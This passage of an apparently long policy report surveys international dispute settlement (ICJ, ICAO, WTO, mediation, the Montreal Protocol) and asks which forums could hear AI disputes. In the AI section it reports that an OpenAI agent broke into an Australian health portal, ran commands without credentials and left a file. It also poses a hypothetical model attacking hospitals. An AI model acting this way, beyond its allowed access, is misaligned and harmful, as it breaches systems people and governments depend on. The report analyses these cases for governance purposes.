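| Court | One party, if the other has consented | Permanent judges | At the International Court of Justice, a request to the UN Security Council |

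Institutions often combine several procedures. A WTO dispute starts with consultations and can end in a binding ruling. At ICAO, a council of governments acts as the tribunal.

### Mediation and fact-finding

A government may accept a settlement through a mediator after rejecting a similar one from a judge. In 1977 an arbitration tribunal awarded Chile three islands near the tip of South America. Argentina declared the award void and nearly invaded in December 1978. Both countries then accepted the Pope as mediator, and in 1984 they signed a treaty that left the islands with Chile but limited its rights in the surrounding sea. Mediation was only part of the reason, because by then Argentina had lost the Falklands War and its military government had fallen.

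China led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), a full-time mediation body in Hong Kong. It handles disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies in different countries. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The IOMed Convention*, 33 countries signed its founding treaty in May 2025, and it opened that October. By August 2026 the treaty had 46 signatories, 16 of which had become full parties, according to The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy* (2026).

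IOMed has resolved its first maritime dispute, but its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, could give few details because mediation is confidential. Conventus Law (2026) reports that the case concerned a chain of charter contracts for a ship, so the case reveals little about how IOMed would handle a dispute between governments. The United States is unlikely to take a dispute with China there because it imposed sanctions on Cheng, a former Hong Kong justice secretary, in 2020. Two African or Asian governments might still find IOMed cheaper than a court, and China's role would matter less to them.

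Fact-finding helps when the parties disagree about what happened. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for torpedo boats, and Britain prepared for war. The two governments asked five admirals from different countries to investigate. The admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid about £65,000. They avoided calling anyone guilty, which made their report easier for Russia to accept.

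An investigation is much less useful when the investigator has a stake in the result. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, so Iran investigated the crash of flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020. ICAO's Council has since adopted an amendment on conflicts of interest in such investigations. The amendment takes effect in November 2028, nearly nine years after the crash, according to the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2026).

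### The Montreal Protocol's committee

The Montreal Protocol has an Implementation Committee for governments that miss their targets on ozone-destroying chemicals. The parties to the treaty elect ten countries to the committee for two-year terms, two from each of five regions. Another party can report a suspected breach, the secretariat can raise one after checking a country's data, and a government can report itself. The committee then works out a plan with the government, and a meeting of all the parties decides what to do. The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a warning, or suspend privileges such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

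In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. The parties made financial help conditional on regular progress reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the export limits, but it ended production in 2000 after foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. A court could have ruled that Russia was in breach, which Russia had already admitted, but the court could not have paid for the closures.

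Russia wanted the money, so it had reason to come forward. Secret production is a harder problem. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell, without a formal ruling against China. This worked because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas from outside the country. A committee that relied on governments' own reports would probably have missed the illegal production.

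### Consent to a court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has 15 judges, whom the General Assembly and Security Council elect for nine-year terms. It decides disputes only between states that have consented. A state can consent to a single case, join a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, or file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The last two can give the Court compulsory jurisdiction, which means it can hear a case without the respondent consenting again. Just over 70 of the UN's 193 members have a declaration in force, many with exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one.

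The United States had a declaration until the 1980s, when Nicaragua used it to sue over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. Once the Court decided to hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its declaration. It lost in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

If a treaty is the only basis for a case, the parties usually argue first over whether the treaty covers the case. Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice in 2022 under the Genocide Convention, because Russia had used false allegations of genocide to justify its invasion. The Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Arab News reported in 2023 that they were continuing. In 2024 the Court ruled that the convention gave it no power over the invasion itself, and kept only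 the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. Rich democracies also contest jurisdiction. In September 2026 Germany asked the Court to throw out a case in which Nicaragua accuses it of facilitating genocide in Gaza, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

### The South China Sea award

States that join the UN's law of the sea convention accept in advance that other members can take them to arbitration over many kinds of dispute. The Philippines began a case against China in January 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about who owned certain islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration by a declaration in 2006.

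In July 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, a five-member tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called the award void and still rejects it. The convention makes awards final and binding but creates no body to enforce them. Chinese coastguard ships have since fired water cannon at Philippine boats near Second Thomas Shoal, which the tribunal placed within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

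Chinese officials also attacked the way the tribunal was chosen. The Philippines picked one arbitrator, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a Japanese judge, appointed the other four. Arbitration would have let China pick one itself and have a say in three more. China gave up that control by not taking part, and the tribunal still ruled against it.

A state that boycotts a case may still comply later. Russia seized a Greenpeace ship flying the Dutch flag in 2013 and refused to take part in the case that the Netherlands brought. It later released the crew and the ship, and in 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle the dispute. Russia gave up little by doing so, whereas complying with the South China Sea award would require China to abandon a claim to a large area of sea.

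### Governments as judges at ICAO

All 193 members of ICAO, including the United States, China and Russia, have accepted a form of compulsory jurisdiction. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, if negotiation cannot settle a disagreement about the convention, any state concerned can take it to the ICAO Council. The Council is made up of 36 governments and also adopts aviation standards. A Council member cannot vote on its own dispute. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitration tribunal that both sides accept.

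Qatar used the procedure in 2017, after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace and airports to its aircraft. The four countries replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which was outside the Council's remit, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. The Council rejected both objections in June 2018 without giving a reason. The four then complained to the ICJ that the Council had voted by secret ballot without deliberating, and that it had given them together only as much speaking time as Qatar alone (Rose 2021, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*).

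The ICJ ruled for Qatar in July 2020. The judges held that a wider political quarrel did not remove the Council's power to decide the part about aviation. Otherwise a respondent could escape any case by choosing a defence unrelated to aircraft. They also found, with hardly any explanation, that the Council's procedure had not been fundamentally unjust, but told the Council to give reasons in future. The four countries lifted their restrictions in January 2021 as part of a political deal, so the Council never ruled on whether the closures were lawful. Rose sees such litigation as a way for a small state to manage a conflict that a court cannot resolve.

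In January 2024, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed another case, accusing Iran of breaking the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft by shooting down flight PS752. Iran objected that the four had never genuinely negotiated and that the United Kingdom had no standing to sue. Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2025) describes a hearing in March 2025 at which each side had 30 minutes to speak and five to reply. The Council asked no questions, went straight to a secret ballot and rejected the objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions.

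This time the Council gave reasons, but by Iran's account it changed the legal argument in one of them after the vote. The text that members voted on said Britain could sue because it was a "State concerned" in the disagreement, while the version Iran received in April said Britain was "specially affected". Iran has an interest in making the procedure look bad, but it attached both texts to its appeal. The appeal was still before the ICJ in March 2026, when the four countries filed their reply (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

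### The ruling on flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, saying it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. The dispute procedure was about 80 years old by then, and ICAO called this the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between members.

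The written decision of 30 June 2025 ordered the three governments to begin negotiating full reparation in good faith, according to the Dutch government's *Eleven Years Since the Downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (2025). The Council did not set an amount. Russia appealed to the ICJ in September, and under the convention an appeal suspends a decision of this kind. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the other members can suspend its vote in ICAO.

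Russia relies mainly on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime. It argues that the convention does not apply to armed conflict, so the Council had no power to hear the case. The American Society of International Law notes that Russia also challenges the evidence, the standard of proof and the decision to hold it responsible. The Council reasoned that lawful self-defence, or military operations that respect the laws of war, would not break the ban. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state which starts an illegal war cannot use that war to escape its duties. He concedes that this argument would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

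Russia also makes a more general objection. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, and that they had rubber-stamped an investigation by hostile countries. She is right that members represent governments. They can take instructions from those governments, and most are not lawyers. The Council also deals with the states it judges on other matters. On 31 March 2026, while Iran was still a respondent in the PS752 case, the Council condemned it for violating the airspace of seven neighbours (ICAO, 2026).

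The MH17 ruling is easier to defend than the procedure that produced it. On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are independent, unanimously found Russia responsible as well. The parties could not vote in the Council and could appeal its decision to judges. The Council was neutral in the sense that no party controlled the decision, but that is a lower standard than the impartiality people expect of a court. A political body can probably decide a case with strong evidence and a clear rule. For harder cases, it would do better to have independent lawyers hear the evidence and draft the findings, and to vote only on whether to accept them.

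### The WTO's timetable

The WTO's procedure gives governments much less discretion. A complaining government can take a case to the next stage even if the respondent objects, and most stages have a deadline.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments | 60 days, after which the complainant can ask for a panel |
| Panel | Usually three trade experts, whom the Director-General appoints if the parties cannot agree | Nine months at most from the creation of the panel to its report |
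| Appeal | Three of the seven members of the Appellate Body | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Compliance | The losing government | A "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months |
| Retaliation | The winning government, with the WTO's permission | 60 days for arbitrators to settle the amount |

All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which formally creates panels, adopts their reports and authorises retaliation. It takes these decisions by reverse consensus, so each step is approved unless every member, including the one requesting it, agrees to reject it. A respondent can delay the creation of a panel only once. For example, India blocked China's first request for a panel on its technology tariffs and solar subsidies in May 2026 but could not block the second a month later, according to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026).

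WTO members had brought about 640 disputes by the end of 2025. The annual number peaked at 50 in 1997 and has since fallen sharply. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 10 new disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025. More than half of all disputes ended without a panel, according to a WTO brochure, so the threat of a ruling may do as much to settle disputes as the rulings themselves.

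A government that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization has to change its policy but does not have to pay for past damage. If it doesn't comply in time, the winner can raise tariffs or suspend other concessions up to the value of the trade it is losing. This works well for large economies. Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies in 2009. The United States then agreed to pay Brazilian cotton farmers $147 million a year, and ended the dispute in 2014 by paying a further $300 million. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won permission to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States has never complied. Antigua could hardly hurt the American economy, and tariffs on American goods would have raised its own prices.

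### Appeals into the void

The WTO's reverse consensus rule, which prevents a single member from blocking a ruling, does not apply to the appointment of Appellate Body judges. Appointments need ordinary consensus, so one member can block them.

The United States has used this power to stop the appeals. American officials complained for years that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, treated its own decisions as precedent and missed its 90-day deadline. The complaint about deadlines was accurate, although *Busier than ever* (2018) links delays in the wider system to a heavy caseload and a shortage of experienced lawyers. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016. Trump's first administration then blocked every appointment, and Biden's did not reverse the policy, as Howse recounts in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. In December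 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. By June 2026 the United States had rejected a proposal to fill the vacancies 98 times, most recently when 130 members put it forward.

Governments can still appeal a WTO panel's ruling, even though the Appellate Body has no judges. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stall the case indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Governments had appealed 32 panel rulings this way by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

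In January 2026 a panel ruled for China in a case about American clean energy tax credits that favoured products with domestic content. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which it keeps from functioning (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*), so China could not enforce a ruling it had won after nearly two years of litigation.

The EU is one of the strongest defenders of the appeals system, but in November 2025 it too appealed a ruling on Indonesian steel to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. In February 2026 its representative said that Indonesia had turned down offers of arbitration and had already appealed a ruling on raw materials to the same body, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). Indonesia had complained in its own appeal in the steel case, filed six days after the EU's, that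 the EU had made no such offer. The incentives resemble the prisoner's dilemma between AI labs, since a government that accepts its defeats while its rivals appeal theirs is bound by rules that its rivals can ignore.

Some governments still accept rulings against them. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists cases from 2020 to 2022 in which parties gave up an appeal or took it to arbitration. The EU also accepted rulings on its palm oil fuel restrictions and has been revising the rules, although Malaysia and Indonesia dispute whether it has done enough.

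### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020, the EU and a group of other WTO members agreed on a substitute for the empty Appellate Body in disputes among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It is based on a little-used article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets members arbitrate by agreement. Each party promises not to block a panel report in a dispute with another party by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Just before the panel publishes its report, either side can ask the panel to suspend its work and can then take the report to three arbitrators, so the report never reaches the stage at which a government could appeal it to the Appellate Body. The award is binding, and the winner can retaliate if the loser ignores it.

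In September 2026 Cambodia became the 62nd member of the arrangement, which now covers 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times. Members include China, Japan, Britain and Brazil, but not the United States. Each case goes to arbitrators drawn by lot from a standing pool of ten, so neither side can pick a friendly judge for it.

The trade figure overstates the arrangement's reach, because both sides of a dispute must be members. If members traded with outsiders as readily as with each other, only about 36% of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would be between two members. The arrangement had produced only two awards by the end of July 2025. The first, in December 2022, went against Colombia over duties on European frozen fries, and more than three years later the EU still considered the matter unresolved. In the second, arbitrators overturned part of a panel ruling that had favoured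 China in a patent dispute with the EU. China had accepted arbitration before it knew who would win, so the arrangement can at least bind one great power.

In June 2022, WTO members set a 2024 deadline for restoring the full dispute settlement system, which they missed. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, produced a draft text in February 2024, but his government reportedly dismissed him a week later. A ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 achieved nothing meaningful on WTO reform in general. By October 2026, members agreed on little beyond better access to the procedure for developing countries, and nobody had reported progress on that since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026).

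The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body restarted discussions in June 2026, and members attended training sessions on the subject in September. But the Third World Network reports that the United States doubts even a reformed system would be viable and has hinted that it prefers to settle disputes bilaterally. The United States therefore no longer objects only to the Appellate Body's errors, and better drafting is unlikely to satisfy it.

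### When states comply

The WTO brochure puts compliance with rulings at about 90%. Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) found that states had obeyed most of that court's final judgments but had obeyed its interim orders less often. This record is better than the South China Sea case would suggest, but it covers only disputes that one side chose to bring.

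*Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 WTO disputes against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, more than half of them against the United States. Drawing on earlier research, Comerma explains that governments sue when they expect the political and economic benefits to justify it. The number of disputes is therefore a poor measure of how often states break the rules.

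The compliance rate in decided cases can overstate how often governments would obey rulings, because complainants favour cases where the government would comply if it lost. Suppose governments break trade rules 100 times and would back down in 60 of those cases if they lost. If complainants bring 50 of those 60 cases but only 5 of the other 40, the losers comply in 50 of 55 cases, or 91%, even though they would have complied in only 60% of all the violations. Settlements lower the observed rate, because the easiest disputes end before a ruling. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

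Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because they agreed only to what they would have done anyway. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested this on an IMF rule against restricting certain international payments. Earlier research had found that countries that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Much of this apparent effect disappeared once von Stein allowed for differences between the countries that accepted the rule and those that did not.

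Abram and Antonia Chayes were more hopeful in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), arguing that most breaches come from vague rules, weak administration or a lack of time, so help works better than punishment. Russia's CFC factories fit this account well, but China's rejection of the 2016 award does not, because China understood the award and had the means to comply. The two accounts may describe different kinds of dispute.

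Delay makes compliance even harder to measure. In 2000 the WTO ruled against an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. In February 2026 the United States was still filing regular status reports on the case, and the EU was still asking it to settle. The EU files similar reports on a 2006 ruling about genetically modified crops. Neither the United States nor the EU has openly defied the WTO, and a researcher could count either case as a failure or as compliance in progress.

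States have complied most readily when the remedy required little of them, when they needed the institution for other things, or when the winner could punish or pay them. They have complied much less readily when a ruling concerned territory or war, or when the winner was a small state acting alone. A government can improve its odds by suing with others, but Comerma notes that countries often stay out of WTO cases even when they have a clear stake, because they can share the benefits of a win without paying for the lawyers.

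## What disputes over AI look like, and who could hear them

No international tribunal has a general power to hear disputes about AI. Which body can hear a complaint depends on who makes it, against whom, and about what, and access is uneven. A Chinese investor who loses control of a European chip company can take the government responsible to arbitration, but a government that finds a foreign company's AI agent in its health system can't take the company's home state to court unless that state consents.

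| Dispute | Parties | Real case | Who can hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by an AI agent across a border | A state against a foreign company, or against the company's home state | OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, 2026 | National courts, for a claim against the company; nobody, for a claim between the states, unless both consent |
| Chip export controls | State against state | China's WTO complaint against the United States, 2022 | A WTO panel, with no working appeal |
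| Government intervention in a technology firm | Foreign investor against state | Wingtech's claim against the Netherlands over Nexperia | Investment arbitrators, if the two countries have a treaty |
| Copyright and contracts | Company against company | Getty Images against Stability AI, 2025 | National courts, or private arbitrators if the parties agreed to them |

### Where each complaint can go

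Prosecutors would have had a simple case if a person had done what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare. According to Information Age, OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, and had created a small test file there. But OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The agent broke no Australian law then in force, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No court has tested that view, because the federal police did not investigate, saying nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts, which would depend on the precautions the company had taken.

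Australia could also sue OpenAI in the United States. Such suits would probably be for negligence, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), and the victim would have to show that the laboratory had not taken precautions against foreseeable harm. Each new breach makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, and no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in by itself.

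A claim against the American government would be harder still. Australia accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and no treaty between them deals with AI incidents. Under the UN's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, disputes go to arbitration and then to the ICJ. But the convention deals mostly with deliberate crimes, and a state can opt out of the dispute clause when it joins.

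Disputes over chip controls do have a forum, the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 12 December 2022 China complained there about American restrictions on exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. It relied on rules against export bans and discrimination between trading partners, among others. Taiwan asked to join the talks between the two, citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue. In its reply, the Office of the US Trade Representative maintained the American position that national security issues are not suitable for WTO dispute settlement.

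China could have asked for a WTO panel in February 2023 to hear its complaint about US semiconductor measures. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still describes the case as pending and lists no step after that month. China seems to have filed the complaint more to protest than to win a ruling. If it won, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and a strict ruling might also endanger China's own export controls on rare earths.

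Investors have a stronger position because some treaties let them bring a case against a state without their own government's involvement. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. The government suspended its order that November, but Wingtech has pursued a claim under a 2001 investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, which lets an investor go to arbitration after six months of talks.

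Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and appliances, not AI processors, but a government that took over a foreign-owned AI laboratory could face the same kind of claim. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, however, so an American laboratory in Shanghai or a Chinese one in California could not bring such a claim.

Private disputes mostly go to national courts, which can disagree. Getty Images, an American photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in London for training an image model on its pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which was about training, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the judge ruled that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics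 they had memorised. No international court can reconcile the two rulings. Companies with a contract can avoid conflicting rulings by naming arbitrators in advance, and courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the arbitrators' decision. Photographers whose work ends up in a training set have no contract with the developer, so they have no such agreement to rely on.

### When a state answers for a company's agent

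Even if a court agreed to hear the case, Australia would have to show that the United States had done something wrong. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, such as its ministries and armed forces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this rule to military AI: if a cyber command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible for the result, regardless of who or what carried out the action.

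Companies are not organs of the state, and a government is responsible for a private party's act only in a few situations, chiefly when the party acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ applied a strict test of control in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). It held that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of rebels it had financed, armed and trained, because it had not controlled the particular operations. On that test, a Pentagon contract or a government licence alone would not make the United States responsible for the acts of OpenAI's agent. A government can also become responsible by adopting an act afterwards, as Iran did when it endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

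Sometimes nobody will know which company to investigate. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent often consists of several copies of different models. Suppose a Brazilian customer runs a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Ireland, and the model hacks a bank in Kenya. Kenya would first have to work out whether Brazil, China or Ireland had a duty to stop it.

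The usual alternative to attribution is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care that people on one's territory do not harm other states. Its best-known source is the ICJ's first contested case, *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the danger, and reasonable action must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

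UN experts adapted this for cyberspace in 2015 and 2021. Under their norm, a state knows of a harmful operation if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith". It should then take reasonable steps to stop the operation, but it does not have to monitor every computer on its territory. The United States would probably meet this standard in the Medicare case, because American officials could hardly have stopped a breach that OpenAI itself had not noticed. The company's security team did not record the breach until August, after a review that covered billions of runs.

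Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty binds anyone. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy agents. Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence is always part of some specific rule. In *Corfu Channel* the rule was the right of ships to pass through coastal waters, and no comparable rule exists for computer networks. Kenny's view better fits what governments have accepted so far, since their own experts called the cyber norm voluntary. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up due diligence as a topic in 2025 and may eventually settle the question.

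Even a binding duty would make a government that requires its laboratories to report incidents responsible for more than one that doesn't, because it would know more. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring governments to have a reporting system.

States disagree on whether a break-in that does no damage is unlawful. According to an analysis in Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state violates sovereignty, while other governments require some harmful effect. The African Union's text covers only access "by a State", so it would not help an African country in Australia's position.

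One option is to stop asking about fault. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes the law as moving from what officials intended towards the consequences of an operation and whether they were foreseeable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further and discusses strict liability and pooled compensation funds like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. A 1972 space treaty already applies strict liability between states. The launching state pays for damage its satellites do on the ground, regardless of fault, even if a private company owned them. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid half. A similar rule for AI agents would have given Australia a claim without having to argue about control. But the liability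 would fall almost entirely on the United States and China, which would have to agree to the rule.

### Security exceptions

A government that clearly broke a trade rule can still plead a security exception, a clause that lets a state protect its essential security interests even if that means departing from its obligations. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods allows any action that a member "considers necessary" for this purpose in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military and "war or other emergency in international relations".

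The words "considers necessary" leave open who decides. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia answered that the WTO could not review its security measures, and the United States took the same view of the law. In 2019 the panel rejected that argument and held that a tribunal decides whether a war or emergency exists. The government defines its own security interests but must do so in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection with them. The panel still ruled for Russia, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

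The American chip controls would have a fair chance under this test, since advanced chips can supply an army and the United States could easily explain the connection. A claim that relations with China amount to an emergency would be weaker. Hong Kong challenged an American rule requiring its goods to be labelled "Made in China", and USTR's *U.S. First Written Submission* (2021) argued that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies. The panel disagreed in December 2022 and found that the tension over Hong Kong was not serious enough to be an emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

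*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) finds the United States largely alone in treating the WTO's essential security exception as entirely self-judging. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks members to adopt that reading officially. If a government invoked the exception, a panel would only "note the invocation" in its report, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The US paper adds that litigating security is futile because no ruling will change a government's mind.

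That is probably true of chips, but it doesn't justify letting a government end any case by invoking security. In 2018 the United States defended tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally, as a security measure. The Biden administration offered a compromise, under which an injured country could bring a "non-violation" claim, accepting that the measure is lawful but seeking compensation for lost trade. China could then recover some compensation for the chips it cannot buy, while the controls would stay. It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports this part of the proposal.

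Investment tribunals have been less consistent. After India cancelled a satellite contract, saying it needed the radio frequencies for its armed forces, two groups of foreign shareholders sued under differently worded treaties. One tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the frequencies, and the other rejected it completely. A claim like Wingtech's may depend as much on the wording of an old treaty as on how dangerous the technology is.

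### Secret evidence and slow courts

Governments are reluctant to show a court how they traced a cyberattack, and companies to show anyone how their models work. The ICJ faced a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*, when it asked Britain for the navy's orders to the ships that had struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The judges also allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence about the mines, because only Albania controlled the area, and sent naval experts to the coast to test whether Albanian lookouts could have seen someone laying them. All of this could help a state that has no access to another country's servers.

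Time is the other difficulty. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the gap between the discovery of a software weakness and an attack on it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. The ICJ can order emergency measures much faster than it decides cases. It took 18 days to order Russia to stop its invasion in 2022, but in that time a company may have deleted its logs and replaced the model. An early order to preserve evidence might help the victim more than a judgment five years later.

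### The clauses on offer

Existing texts on AI offer very different ways to handle disputes. Under Article 29 of the Council of Europe's convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), governments seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They can ask the conference of the parties to help them reach a "friendly settlement", and the conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the convention. If one side refuses, nothing further happens. EU members apply EU rules among themselves, so the EU's court could hear some of their disputes. For everyone else, the clause does little more than confirm that they may negotiate. The convention's exemptions for defence and national security further limit the disputes the clause covers.

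MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give a government accused of breaking the ban on superintelligence 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The 15-member Executive Council could then rule on the matter and demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Ten members make a quorum, so if a majority of those present is enough, six governments could order a country to surrender its chips. The draft provides no appeal to a court and doesn't require a member to abstain in its own case.

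Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that refuses to comply risks attack. The Council can recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. A member can also take such action on its own judgement if it has "credible evidence", and the Council reviews the strike afterwards. Force is meant to be a last resort, and a government can use the same procedure to complain about a wrongful strike, but only after it has lost its data centre. The draft makes sense only if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. It would be a poor way to settle other disputes, and some incidents, such as an ordinary break-in at a hospital, would not breach it at all.

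*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lies between the two. A Chinese researcher and a Britain-based researcher led the work, with contributors from several countries and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The report calls for a "United Nations-centered" framework and uses the WTO as its model for resolving disputes.

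If an AI body copied the WTO's procedure in full, a member could not stop a case against it by refusing to take part, and the winner could retaliate if the loser did not comply. The procedure would suit AI less well for two reasons. WTO members retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions, so an AI treaty would first have to create benefits that members could withdraw, such as access to chips, models or test results. WTO panels also have detailed rules to apply, while states have yet to agree on what a government owes other countries when an AI model causes harm. An appeal stage would also need a way of choosing judges that no single member can block.

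### An attack on hospitals

Suppose the booking and pharmacy systems of twelve hospitals in state A fail in a cyberattack that lasts 30 hours and costs $60 million. Investigators trace the commands to servers in state B and think they came from a model built by B's largest developer. A announces that B's model attacked its hospitals. B denies it and withholds the developer's logs, citing trade secrets and national security.

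**Incident channel.** Six hours into the attack, A's cyber agency contacts its counterpart in B with the times, server addresses and commands. It asks B to stop the traffic and preserve the logs. For this to work, someone in B has to be on duty at night, the two agencies need an agreed format, and B needs a law that lets officials order the developer to do both. Even if B ignores the message, it has had notice in good faith and can't later claim that it didn't know.

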